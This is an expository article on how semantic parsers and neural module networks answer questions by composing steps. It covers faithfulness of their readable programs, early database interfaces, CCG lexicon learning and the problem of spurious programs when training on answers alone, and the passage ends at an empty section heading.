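# Neural module networks and semantic parsing: early systems that answered questions by composing steps

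## Answering a question by composing steps

In question answering, an artificial intelligence system receives a question in ordinary language and a source to answer it from (a database, a table, a photograph, a passage of text), and returns an answer. Some questions need one look-up, while others need several operations in the right order. To name the tallest mountain in Europe, for example, a system has to collect the mountains, keep the European ones, compare their heights and report the highest.

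Before large language models, two families of systems handled such questions by laying out the operations explicitly. A semantic parser translates the question into a small program in a formal language and then runs it. A neural module network assembles a network for each question from smaller networks with names such as `find`, `filter` or `count`. Much of the appeal of both designs was that they produce steps a person can read. A reader can look for the step that caused a wrong answer, and the steps behind a right answer seem to explain it. Whether the steps can be trusted in this way is harder to determine than it looks.

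### Translating the question and running the translation

Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, explains semantic parsing with the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" The parser turns it into

`max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10))`

This is the program, the explicit sequence or tree of operations that the system runs to answer the question. Semantic parsing researchers also call it a logical form. It runs from the inside out. `primes` stands for the set {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …} and `(−∞, 10)` for all the numbers below 10. ∩ keeps the numbers that are in both sets, which leaves {2, 3, 5, 7}, and `max` picks the largest, 7. The result of running a program on a given table, database, image or text is its denotation, which here is 7.

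The design borrows two ideas from formal semantics, the logical study of meaning. The first is that symbols in a program are only labels until the executor, the component that runs programs, looks them up in a particular source. This separates understanding a sentence from knowing about the world. Liang remarks that one can understand the question about primes without working out the answer. The second is compositionality, which means that the denotation of an expression depends on the denotations of its parts. This is why a small set of operations can cover a very wide range of questions.

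The parser still has to learn which program goes with which question. Liang's toy grammar contains a rule that translates "largest" as `max` and a nonsense rule that translates it as `min`, because the system has no basis for choosing between them before training. The nonsense rule produces `min(primes ∩ (−∞, 10))`, a valid program that returns 2, the smallest prime below 10 instead of the largest.

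### Building a network from named parts

An executor of this sort needs data that somebody has already sorted into symbols, so it can't work directly on a photograph. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, describe module networks as an extension of semantic parsing that replaces the fixed executor with a learned one. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, similarly say that their system constructs neural networks "instead of logical forms".

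A module is a component, usually a small neural network, named after the operation it performs. For each question, the system chooses an arrangement of modules, called a layout. The layout for "What color is the bird?" is `describe[color]` on top of `find[bird]`. Given the image and the word "bird", the `find` module assigns weights that sum to 1 across positions in the image, ideally with most of the weight on the bird. The `describe` module then uses those weights to average the image features and predicts a color from the average. For "Where is the bird?" the system could keep `find[bird]` and change only the module above it.

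The same approach works on text. Gupta and colleagues use the program `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))` to answer the question "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" from a match report. `find` should mark every mention of a field goal, `filter` should keep those from the second quarter, `find-max-num` should select the longest, and `relocate` should move from that kick to the kicker's name.

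In Liang's example, `max` computes a maximum because a programmer wrote it to, whereas a neural module has to learn its function. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), who introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, stress that their module names are "a notational convenience". Nothing forces the module labelled "cat" to recognise cats rather than couches, or the one labelled "and" to compute an intersection rather than a union. They expected the right behaviour to emerge from training because each module is used in many layouts. Whatever it learns has to be useful in all of them, and the behaviour that fits best overall ought to be the one its name describes. This is a good argument, and much of the later evidence bears on how far it holds.

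What a module learns also depends on what the training data contain. End-task supervision uses only the correctness of the final answer, so the system must work out the steps itself. Program supervision also supplies the correct program for each question. Module-output supervision supplies the correct output for individual modules, such as the outlines of all the dogs in a photograph for `find[dogs]`. Liang notes that crowdworkers can provide answers much more easily than logical forms, and marking up every intermediate step is presumably more laborious still. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) observe that modules typically learn from end-task supervision only. With that supervision alone, modules in the middle of a program are never corrected directly.

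### When a readable account is a true one

A program whose steps have English names makes a convincing explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that people often conflate when they call a system "interpretable": plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the system reached its answer. They worry about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. A judge who reads a persuasive account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning, may be worse off than a judge with no account.

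Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use two extreme cases to show that neither faithfulness nor plausibility guarantees the other. A printout of all the numbers inside a network would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it. Conversely, one could ask people which features they would use to decide a case and present their answer as the model's explanation. They would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

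Jacovi and Goldberg advise against exempting any design from this worry because it seems "inherently interpretable", which they treat as a claim that needs checking. Semantic parsers and module networks therefore need checking too, even if their steps are the computation and there is no separate commentary that could be false. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the example of attention weights, the numbers that show how strongly a network draws on each word, which researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on them. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, since almost any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that the worry matters just as much for current systems, which write out reasoning before they answer. They estimate that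 21.7% of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 treat such text as a true account of how the model works.

For a system that composes steps, faithfulness comes down to three questions.

A spurious program gives the correct answer without expressing the question. For example, a program for finding the largest prime below 10 that uses `min` in place of `max` returns 2 instead of 7, so the error is visible in the answer. If the question is the largest prime below 3, both versions return 2 because only one prime qualifies, and the answer gives a system no basis for learning to prefer the right program. Gupta and colleagues list spurious programs among the main obstacles to training on answers, because many incorrect programs yield the correct answer and training then rewards the parser for them.

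When a parser queries a database, its operations are ordinary code, so there is little doubt that each step does what its name describes. Whether this is true of neural modules is an open question. Lyu and colleagues consider the program `compare(count(donuts), count(bagels))`, which is meant to determine whether an image contains more donuts than bagels. In principle, `compare` could produce the final answer without using either count. Milder departures from the intended behavior occur in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of systems that answer questions about images, describes a module network in which most modules behaved largely as intended but one had become a preprocessing step for the others.

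To check this, somebody has to decide what `find[dogs]` should return. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on correct answers from human annotators, because annotators record what a model should do, which may differ from what it did. Subramanian and colleagues do compare module outputs with human annotations, and they call the property they measure module-wise faithfulness. Their approach is defensible because the module's name is part of the explanation. Someone who reads `find[dogs]` will expect it to return every dog, and the comparison tests that expectation. However, the comparison counts a perceptual error, such as missing a dog behind a sofa, against a module in the same way as a change of function.

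The 2015 network of Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' prediction with that of a recurrent network, which predicted an answer from the text of the question alone. This was sensible because the question "what color is the bear?" has a likely answer, brown, even when the picture is poor, and because the parser had discarded grammatical detail that decides between "kite" and "kites". But an answer of "brown" may then depend little on any module that located a bear. The recurrent network is a side path, meaning a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the named steps.

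Some ways of bypassing the intended steps are easy to miss because they are labeled as modules. Subramanian and colleagues built a version of their text system with a module called `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the passage and can be the entire program. One of the `count` modules they tested receives the objects' visual features as well as the output of the earlier steps, so it can do work meant for `find` and `filter`.

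The three questions do not matter equally for the two designs. If a parser has a fixed executor and a clean database, nearly all of its risk of error lies in translating the question. A module network can run the right program and still fail because of its modules or the components around them.

### Three dogs, two of them black

A network can give the correct answer even when one of its steps fails. In an example adapted from Subramanian and colleagues, a network was used to check whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" was true of a photograph. It correctly answered False, although its `find` step had missed one of the dogs.

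Suppose an image shows three dogs, two black and one brown, and the system has to judge the statement "there are two black dogs". The program is

`equal(count(filter[black](find[dogs])), 2)`

and it expresses the statement correctly. Here are two ways in which the network might run it.

| Step | Intended run | Collapsed run |
|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | all three dogs | the two black dogs |
| `filter[black]` | keeps the two black dogs | passes on everything it receives |
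| `count` | 2 | 2 |
| `equal(…, 2)` | True | True |

In the collapsed run, `find` selects only the black dogs and `filter` removes nothing. The answer is the same as in the intended run, so training on answers does not separate the two. In the image networks of Subramanian and colleagues, `find` gives each candidate object a number between 0 and 1, `filter` multiplies that number by a score of its own, and the simplest version of `count` adds up the results. With the dogs in the order black, black, brown, `find` outputs (1, 1, 1) in the intended run and the scores of `filter` are (1, 1, 0). In the collapsed run, `find` outputs (1, 1, 0) and the scores are (1, 1, 1). Multiplying position by position gives (1, 1, 0) in both runs, which adds up to 2. The product for the brown dog is 0 whether `find`, `filter` or both give it a 0.

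Program supervision does not help, since both runs already use the correct program. Supervising the module outputs would help, because an annotation that marks three dogs would show that the output of the collapsed `find` is wrong.

Another question about the same image might expose a `find` module that returns only the black dogs when it should return all of them. The program for "how many dogs are there?" is `count(find[dogs])`, so the system would wrongly answer 2. Training on answers would then have an error to correct, and the simplest correction is for `find` to return all the dogs and for `filter` to select the black ones. Andreas and colleagues were counting on this effect when they used the same module for many questions.

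The pressure works only if `find[dogs]` receives the same input in both questions, and in later networks it often does not. Language encoders such as BERT, widely used from about 2018, produce contextualised representations, in which the vector for one word also carries information about the rest of the input. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of "red car". A `find` module that attends only to the word "car" may still receive a vector that carries information about "red", and so may learn to find red cars, which makes `filter[red]` redundant.

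The same thing happens with the dogs. In "there are two black dogs", the vector for "dogs" includes the colour, and `find` marks two animals. In "how many dogs are there?" it doesn't include the colour, and `find` marks three. The system answers True and 3, both correct. Further questions need not expose the fault, because `find` can adapt to the context of each one. When it does, no number of answers will reveal the fault, and someone has to inspect the run on the original sentence and compare what `find[dogs]` returned with the number of dogs in the picture.

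## Semantic parsers trained on annotated logical forms, 1970s to 2010

A semantic parser that queries a database cannot go wrong in this way. If the database lists three dogs, the operation that fetches dogs returns all three, whatever else the sentence mentions. Researchers had been building such parsers for decades before neural modules appeared. At first they wrote the translation rules by hand, and later they trained the parsers on questions that experts had paired with the correct logical forms.

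### Rules written by hand

The best-known early system was LUNAR, William Woods's interface to a database of chemical analyses of moon rocks. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (1995), note that the builders of LUNAR and its contemporaries each had one database in mind, which made the systems hard to move to another. Warren and Pereira, in *An Efficient Easily Adaptable System for Interpreting Natural Language Queries* (1982), tried to make this easier with Chat-80, which answered questions about world geography.

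Chat-80 translated the question into logic, rearranged the logical expression so that it would run quickly, and then ran it. One example is "Which European country exports no arms to countries in Africa?", which becomes

```
answer(C) <= european(C) & country(C) &
    \+exists(X, arm(X) &
        exists(C1, country(C1) & in(C1,africa) & exports(C,X,C1)))
```

In words, C is an answer if C is European, C is a country, and the system cannot show that there is an armament X and an African country C1 such that C exports X to C1. The nouns, verbs and adjectives have become predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of particular objects. Small words such as "no" determine the logical structure around them. Much of the difficulty is in nesting the pieces correctly. If the clause about African countries were outside the negation, the question would be about countries that export no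 arms to certain African countries but may export them to others.

The symbol `\+` means "cannot be shown from the database". Warren and Pereira used it because standard negation is awkward to implement and seemed inappropriate for many purposes. As a result, if nobody has entered a country's arms exports, the system treats that country as exporting no arms.

Warren and Pereira wanted to constrain English until it became "a formal, but user-friendly, query language". Users found the limits of such a language hard to learn. Masque, a system based on Chat-80's code, could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering". Androutsopoulos and colleagues add that people often could not tell whether a system had rejected their wording or had no data on the subject. Some kept rephrasing questions about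 salaries to a system that had no salary data.

### From rules to examples

John Zelle and Raymond Mooney's CHILL, presented in 1996, learned to translate from examples. Its best-known test was GeoQuery, a database of about 800 facts about United States geography with a collection of English questions, many of them written by students. The collection began with 250 questions and grew to 880, and researchers call the full set Geo880. Each question came with a query in the logic programming language Prolog. For "What is the capital of the state with the biggest population?" the query is

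`answer(C, (capital(S,C), largest(P, (state(S), population(S,P)))))`

The innermost part finds a state S with population P, `largest` keeps the state with the greatest P, and `capital` returns that state's capital C.

CHILL's parser read the question word by word, put what it read on a stack, and combined items on the stack into larger pieces of the query. The University of Texas at Austin, where Zelle and Mooney worked, describes CHILL as learning the rules for choosing among the moves possible at each point. The resulting parsers did better than the hand-built interface that came with the database. However, somebody had to supply CHILL with a lexicon, a list pairing words with predicates, in advance. A later addition could learn one with almost the same accuracy.

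In a Stanford lecture, *From utterances to logical forms*, MacCartney (2014) dates the "modern era" of semantic parsing from Zettlemoyer and Collins's 2005 paper, *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*. Their system learned most of its lexicon together with a statistical model for choosing between readings.

### One question from words to answer

Liang divides a semantic parsing system of this kind into five components. The grammar defines the candidate logical forms, the model scores them, the parser searches for those with high scores, and the executor runs the top-scoring one. The learner sets the model's weights from training examples and may also add rules to the grammar.

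Zettlemoyer and Collins used combinatory categorial grammar, in which nearly all the information sits in the lexicon. Each entry gives a word a grammatical category and a meaning. Four entries are enough for this question:

| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| what | `(S/(S\NP))/N` | `λf.λg.λx. f(x) ∧ g(x)` |
| states | `N` | `λx. state(x)` |
| border | `(S\NP)/NP` | `λx.λy. borders(y,x)` |
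| Texas | `NP` | `texas` |

N stands for noun, NP for noun phrase and S for sentence. An expression of category `A/B` combines with a B on its right to form an A, and one of category `A\B` combines with a B on its left to form an A. So "border" combines first with a noun phrase on its right, the thing bordered, and then with one on its left, the thing that borders it. In the last column, `λx. state(x)` is a function that returns true for states and false for everything else, so it defines the set of states. ∧ means "and".

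When two neighbouring expressions fit together, the grammar applies the meaning of one to the meaning of the other.

1. "border" takes "Texas". The result has category `S\NP` and meaning `λy. borders(y,texas)`, the things that border Texas.
2. "what" takes "states". The result has category `S/(S\NP)` and meaning `λg.λx. state(x) ∧ g(x)`, the states that meet some further condition g.
3. "what states" takes "border Texas", which supplies the condition. The result is a complete sentence with the meaning `λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x,texas)`.

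A lexicon usually allows other derivations too. Suppose it also has an entry for "border" with the arguments reversed, `λx.λy. borders(x,y)`. The same three steps then yield `λx. state(x) ∧ borders(texas,x)`, the states that Texas borders. To rank the candidates, Zettlemoyer and Collins used a log-linear model:

`P(L, T | S; θ) = exp(f(L,T,S) · θ) / Σ exp(f(L′,T′,S) · θ)`

Here S is the sentence, L is a candidate logical form, and T is the derivation, the sequence of steps that led to it. The vector f(L,T,S) counts how often the derivation uses each lexical entry, and the vector θ holds a learned weight for each entry. The dot product multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results to give the derivation's score. The exponential makes every score positive. Dividing by the sum in the denominator, which covers all derivations (L′,T′) that the grammar allows for the sentence, makes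 the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose these are the only two derivations, and training has given the correct entry for "border" a weight of 1 and the reversed one a weight of −1. The other three entries occur in both derivations, so their weights cancel out. The correct reading then has probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or about 0.88, and the reversed reading has about 0.12. Liang does the same calculation for the `max` and `min` rules of his toy grammar.

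Several derivations can end in the same logical form, so the parser adds up their probabilities and picks the logical form with the largest total. Because the number of derivations can be very large, the parser drops unpromising partial ones. The executor then looks up `state` and `borders` in the database and returns New Mexico, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana.

The reversed program would return the same four states because bordering is mutual, so one cannot tell from the answer which program ran. The mistake would be obvious with a verb such as "run through", which Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser translated as `traverse`, because the reversed program would search for states that flow through rivers and find none.

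Zettlemoyer and Collins mention that "New York" might have one lexical entry for the city and another for the state. The model's features count entries and ignore context, so in every question the parser will choose the entry with the higher weight, unless the grammar rules it out.

### How the lexicon was learned

The training data paired each sentence with its logical form but did not show which word contributed which part. Zettlemoyer and Collins started with a small lexicon of names taken from the database, such as the states, and hand-written entries for general words such as "what". A procedure called GENLEX proposed the remaining entries. It broke the logical form into parts, built every category its rules allowed, and paired each category with every word or string of words in the sentence.

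Most of these proposed entries are nonsense, such as one that treats "border" as a name for Texas. The four-word question "What states border Texas" contains ten strings of neighbouring words, and the rules produce eight categories from its logical form, which makes 80 candidate entries. The learner therefore alternated between two steps. It kept only the entries used in the highest-scoring derivations of each annotated logical form, then adjusted the weights to make the annotated logical forms more probable. On Geo880, this cut the average number of entries per training example from 393.8 to 5.1.

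To adjust an entry's weight, the learner computes how often, on average, derivations of the annotated logical form use the entry, and subtracts the average for derivations of any logical form. If the two entries for "border" start with equal weight, each has probability 0.5. The correct entry appears in every derivation of the annotated form, so the difference is 1 − 0.5 and its weight rises. The reversed entry appears in none of them, so the difference is 0 − 0.5 and its weight falls. The learner can make this adjustment even though both programs give the same answer, because the training data includes the annotated program.

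Zettlemoyer and Collins trained their system on 600 of the Geo880 questions and tested it on the other 280, counting a translation as correct only if the whole logical form was correct. It correctly translated 96.25% of the questions it parsed and 79.29% of all test questions. It therefore produced no logical form for about 18% of the test questions and a wrong one for about 3%. COCKTAIL, an earlier system that came with an extensive lexicon, scored 89.92% and 79.40% on the same measures, though under a slightly different test procedure.

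Many of the failures came from word order. The learner could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because GENLEX had no entry for combining "run" with a "through" that had moved to the front. Zettlemoyer and Collins's later paper, *Online Learning of Relaxed CCG Grammars for Parsing to Logical Form*, relaxed the grammar to permit such word orders with a learned penalty. On questions about airline flights, they reached 86% on a combined measure of precision and recall for fully correct analyses.

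### What the database guaranteed

Training determined the lexicon's entries and their weights, but it did not change the facts behind `state` or `borders`, which were already in the database. The predicate `state` therefore picks out the same objects in "What states border Texas?" as in "How many states are there?", and training cannot restrict it to the states that border Texas. If the executor's code is correct, a wrong answer must come from the translation or the data.

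The data contained some errors. The Geo880 test set includes the question "which state is the smallest?", and MacCartney's notebook on the data shows the recorded answer as District of Columbia. The District is not a state, but the database lists it as one. A parser can translate this question correctly and still return a wrong answer, which is then scored as correct because it matches the answer in the test set.

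A fixed meaning can also differ from the one a reader expects. In the geography domain, `size` returns land area, so someone who takes "largest state" to mean the most populous will expect California and get Alaska. They can't spot the misunderstanding by reading the program unless they know how the database defines `size`. But they can look up the definition, and it applies to every question.

The guarantee covers running the program but not choosing it, which depends on learned weights. These weights were also fairly easy to inspect. In one training run, the entries with the highest weights included "the highest", meaning the one with the greatest elevation, and "the longest", meaning the one with the greatest length. But incorrect entries can still produce a correct logical form. For the training sentence "Utah borders Idaho", with the logical form `borders(utah,idaho)`, GENLEX proposes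 entries in which "Utah" means `idaho`, "Idaho" means `utah`, and "borders" has its arguments reversed. Together, these three wrong entries produce the correct logical form.

In practice, the initial lexicon prevented this. Its entries started with a weight of 0.1 and all others with 0.01, so the correct derivation began with a score of 0.21 and the scrambled one with 0.03. If the scrambled entries had survived, anyone reading the lexicon would have noticed "Utah" translated as `idaho`, because `idaho` has a fixed meaning.

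### The price

Zettlemoyer and Collins chose their form of supervision because it required relatively little annotation. Earlier work on learning this kind of grammar with meanings had required a full derivation for every sentence. Even so, someone who knew the formal language had to write a logical form for each question. The existing annotations for Geo880 and for a second set of 640 questions about job listings were in Prolog, so Zettlemoyer and Collins had to convert them by hand into their own notation.

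Both the domains and the formal languages were narrow. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Geoquery* documentation, the original query language was designed to translate sentences directly into database queries, not to represent natural language in general. *Inducing probabilistic CCG grammars from logical form with higher-order unification* (2010) presented a method that did not depend on a particular human or formal language. This made parsers easier to adapt to new languages, but the method still learned from sentences paired with logical forms.

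These systems also needed a database. Before anyone could ask a question, somebody had to decide which predicates it would contain and record which objects satisfied them. Setting up an interface was slow too. In 1985 the firm Ovum predicted that natural language interfaces would be a standard option for database software by 1987. In 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still regarded them as research or exotic systems, and attributed this to the interfaces' own problems and to the success of graphical and form-based alternatives.

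Researchers first set out to remove the need for annotated logical forms. Around 2010 they began to train parsers on answers alone, which also removed the evidence the learner had used to order the arguments of `borders`.

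## Learning programs from answers alone, 2010 to 2018

An annotator needs only a map to label "What states border Texas?" with its answer instead of its program. James Clarke and colleagues trained a parser on answers in 2010, and Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein did so in 2011. Because answers were easier to collect than programs, researchers could move beyond small databases. In 2013 Jonathan Berant and colleagues trained a parser for Freebase, a very large public database of general facts. Their collection, WebQuestions, contains 5,810 questions that people had asked on the web, according to *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (Cheng and Lapata, 2018). In 2015 Panupong Pasupat and Liang released WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about Wikipedia tables. Its training part has 14,152 questions about 1,679 tables, according to *Inferring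 Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016). The test questions are about tables that the parser has never seen, so nobody can write a lexicon for their columns in advance.

### What training on answers rewards

With no annotated program to imitate, the parser learns by trying programs and checking what they return. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, write the objective as

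`p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · R(z, k, y)`

Here x is the question, k is the table or database, y is the correct answer, and the sum runs over all programs z. The parser assigns each program a probability p(z | x). R is 1 if running z on k returns y, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total probability of all programs that return the right answer, and the goal of training is to maximize it. Since nobody can list every program, in practice the sum covers only those found by a search.

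The objective treats all programs with the right answer alike. Consider the top five rows of an Olympic medal table that Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) use in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*:

| Rank | Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet Union | 50 | 27 | 22 |
| 2 | United States | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| 3 | East Germany | 20 | 23 | 23 |
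| 4 | West Germany | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| 5 | Japan | 13 | 8 | 8 |

The question is "which nation earned the most gold medals?" Two candidate programs are

`print(nation, argmax(rows, gold))`

`print(nation, first(rows))`

`argmax` picks the row with the highest number in the gold column, and `first` picks the top row whatever it contains. Both return the Soviet Union, so R is 1 for both. A program that adds up all three kinds of medal and picks the highest total also succeeds, because the Soviet Union has 99 medals and the United States 94. A parser that always chose `first` on this question would score as well as one that always chose `argmax`.

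Training can even widen a wrong program's lead. Suppose the parser gives the spurious `first` program a probability of 0.18 and the correct `argmax` program 0.02, and spreads the other 0.80 over programs that return wrong answers. The programs that return the right answer then have a total probability of 0.20. In the simplest model, each program has its own score, and training increases the logarithm of that total. A training step changes a program's score in proportion to its share of the total minus its own probability. This is 0.18/0.20 − 0.18 = 0.72 for `first` and 0.02/0.20 − 0.02 = 0.08 for `argmax`, so the spurious program's score rises nine times as fast.

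Reinforcement learning, in which the parser tries programs and receives a reward for each success, has the same bias. It maximises the average reward, which equals the sum above without the logarithm if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each change is multiplied by 0.20, giving 0.144 and 0.016, so the ratio between them stays at nine to one. When the parser almost never finds a right answer, the changes become too small to learn from.

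The search adds to the problem. Most of these parsers use beam search, which builds programs piece by piece and keeps only the most probable beginnings at each step. Once a spurious program has received some reward, its beginning can push the correct program's beginning off the list, and a program that the parser never completes can't receive any reward. Kelvin Guu and colleagues tried to correct both effects in 2017 with a method called RANDOMER. It adds randomness to the search so that less probable beginnings sometimes survive. It also evens out the weights by raising each successful program's share to a power β between 0 and 1, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Goldman and colleagues used this setting on a task of their own and found that the reweighting helped slightly but the random search did not.

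RANDOMER makes the correct program more likely to be kept during the search, but it does not identify which program is correct. Other questions provide some evidence, because the parser uses the same parameters for all of them. When `first` gives the wrong answer on a medal table in alphabetical order, training lowers its probability after "the most" in general. This effect is weaker when more tables list the winner in the first row, as medal tables tend to do.

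### Altering the table

Pasupat and Liang looked for tables on which the candidate programs would disagree. In one of their examples, a table lists an athlete's results and the question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The athlete came first in Finland in 2003 and in Thailand in 2007, and the last row is a seventh place in China in 2008, so the answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the last first-place row and returns its venue. One spurious program picks the first-place finish with the longest time, which was a relay in Thailand. Another subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and returns the venue for 2007.

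Before Pasupat and Liang could remove spurious programs, they had to find all the candidates. Their earlier parser kept the search manageable by restricting which operations could combine, but its candidates included the correct program for only 53.5% of the questions they checked. The 2016 rules were much looser and allowed more programs, so they grouped partial programs by type, size and result. If two fragments return the same row, a larger program will give the same answer with either one, so the search can carry one forward and fill in the others at the end. This works because programs with different meanings often return the same result, which is also why spurious programs are a problem.

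The search found every program up to a fixed size that gave the right answer, about 25,000 per question on average. The correct program was among them for 76% of 300 questions, compared with 53.7% for beam search using the same loose rules. The improvement from 53.5% to 76% therefore came from using both broader rules and an exhaustive search. This worsened the problem of spurious programs, because the larger set of candidates contained more of them.

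To remove these, Pasupat and Liang generated fictitious tables by drawing new cells for each column from the cells already in it. On one table, the correct program for the athlete returns China and the longest-time program returns Germany. The program that subtracts a year also returns China, so this table doesn't distinguish it from the correct program. On another table, the correct program returns Finland and the year-subtracting program returns China.

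People then had to answer the question on the new tables. Since this costs money, Pasupat and Liang generated 30 tables per question and chose the five whose answers would be most informative. They first put programs that gave identical answers on all 30 tables into one class. If a set of tables splits the classes into groups F that give different answers, the remaining uncertainty about the correct class is

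`(1/|Q|) Σ |F| log |F|`

where |Q| is the number of classes and |F| is the number in a group. With eight classes and logarithms to base 2, the uncertainty starts at 3 bits. A table that splits them into four pairs leaves 1 bit. A table on which seven classes agree and one differs leaves about 2.5 bits, so it is hardly worth an annotator's time.

Pasupat and Liang tested the filter on questions for which they had written a correct program by hand. When that program supplied the answers for the five tables, the filter ruled out 98.3% of the spurious programs. With answers from crowdworkers it ruled out 92.1%, not counting the questions on which annotation went wrong. The crowd's answers eliminated every candidate in 11.3% of the examples and the correct class in 9%. Some workers made mistakes, some interpreted the question differently on the new table, and some tables made no sense, such as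 those in which a person died before being born. Allowing each program one disagreement reduced the share of examples with no candidates left to 3%, but the filter then ruled out only 78% of the spurious programs.

The average correct class contained about 3,000 programs, all different ways of computing the same thing. If a question has 25,000 successful programs, about 22,000 of them are spurious, and a filter that removes 92.1% of those would leave roughly 1,700. This is a rough estimate from averages over different sets of questions, but it suggests that the correct programs, a small minority before filtering, would outnumber the spurious ones afterward.

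Some spurious programs can remain however many of these tables are used, because Pasupat and Liang kept sorted columns sorted when they drew new cells. The gold column in the medal table runs from highest to lowest. If every fictitious version keeps that order, the top row always has the most golds, so `first` and `argmax` give the same answer and fall into the same class. Correct answers from an annotator on a thousand such tables would not separate them, but moving one row would.

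### One program for four images

Goldman and colleagues worked on a task with an even weaker training signal. Each example in the Cornell Natural Language for Visual Reasoning corpus pairs a statement, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall", with an image of coloured shapes in boxes. Their parser translates the statement into a program and runs it on a structured description of the image to decide whether the statement is true. With only two possible answers, a random program has about an even chance of giving the right one.

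The corpus shows each statement with four different images, and Goldman and colleagues rewarded a program only if it gave the right answer for all four. This reduces the chance that a random guess is rewarded from 1/2 to 1/16. Their search kept 40 programs at a time, so if all were random guesses, about 20 would match one image and two or three would match all four. The 1/16 figure assumes that a program's successes on the four images are independent, which is unlikely for a program that is nearly right. For example, "exactly two" and "at least two" give the same answer unless an image contains three or more of the objects being counted, and Goldman and colleagues found that their trained parser sometimes confused these phrases.

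The rule still made a large difference. On the development set, the full system judged 85.7% of the examples correctly, and it was consistent (right on all four images) for 67.4% of the statements. When a program could be rewarded based on a single image, accuracy fell to 58.2% and consistency to 11.2%. Always answering "true" gives an accuracy of 55.3%, so a parser trained without the rule had learned very little.

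With this rule alone, training from scratch reached only 53.2% accuracy and 7.1% consistency, because the parser could not find enough good programs to start from. Goldman and colleagues therefore replaced specific words with categories, so that "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" became the same pattern. They wrote programs for 106 such patterns by hand and generated thousands of training examples from them. During training, they also recorded which abstract programs had succeeded for each pattern, so that a program that worked for one statement could guide the search for another. The finished parser reached 82.5% accuracy on the hidden test set, 14.7 points above the best earlier result. Part of this result came from the hand-written programs, though there were far fewer of them than one per question.

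### Evidence from the wording and from other programs

A spurious program often leaves out something that the question mentions. `first` doesn't mention gold medals, so a person who saw only that program could hardly guess the question. Cheng and Lapata trained a second network to reconstruct the question from the program and treated its success as a sign that the program expressed the question. For "who are coca-cola's endorsers", their original parser had favoured a program about the nutrients in food, and the new training lowered that program's score. It also corrected an error on a question about the baseball teams that Dave Eiland had coached, for which the original parser had looked up the teams in his batting statistics. The overall gain was small. On SPADES, a set of 93,319 fill-in-the-blank questions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 32.4 to 33.1. Adding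 a lexicon of phrases and their database relations raised it to 37.6.

Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, gave a program extra reward if it translated a phrase in the same way as the successful programs for another statement containing that phrase. For example, "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a phrase, so their correct programs should share the corresponding operations.

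This requires a formal language in which each phrase can have a single translation, and the existing language for the visual reasoning corpus did not allow that. It had one function for counting the colours of objects in an image and another for counting them within each box, so "items of at least two different colors" became different code in different sentences. Replacing such functions with reusable ones raised consistency on the public test set from 61.3% to 69.6%, before any change to the training. The additional reward raised it to 71.0%, so most of the improvement came from redesigning the language by hand. When Lee and colleagues later combined the redesigned language with a wider search, the reward gave no further improvement.

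Lee and colleagues used a vote: they ran all the successful programs for a question on images or tables from other training examples and discarded those whose results differed most from the majority. These extra runs don't require known answers, because the programs are only compared with each other. In the full ten-row medal table, a program that counts the nations with more than ten silver medals returns 5, and so does a program that looks up Japan's rank. Once the names and columns change, the two programs will usually give different results.

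The vote identifies the correct program only if spurious programs disagree with one another. For "There are 2 black blocks", Lee and colleagues had labelled "exactly two" as the correct reading, but programs meaning "at least two" outvoted the correct ones, and the filter discarded them. When they checked 30 training examples by hand, nearly everything the filter had removed was spurious, but 60% of the spurious programs remained. A stricter threshold removed 82% of the spurious programs but produced a worse parser, possibly because it discarded too many correct programs early in training. Weighting the votes by the parser's own probabilities also worsened the results. Lee and colleagues suspect that this reinforced spurious programs to which the parser already gave high probability, much as the training objective does.

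With the best settings, the filter raised average test consistency on visual reasoning from 74.0% to 75.2% and test accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 44.5% to 44.8%. Thirteen years after Clarke and colleagues' parser, researchers were still removing spurious programs indirectly and making small gains.

### Neural Programmer

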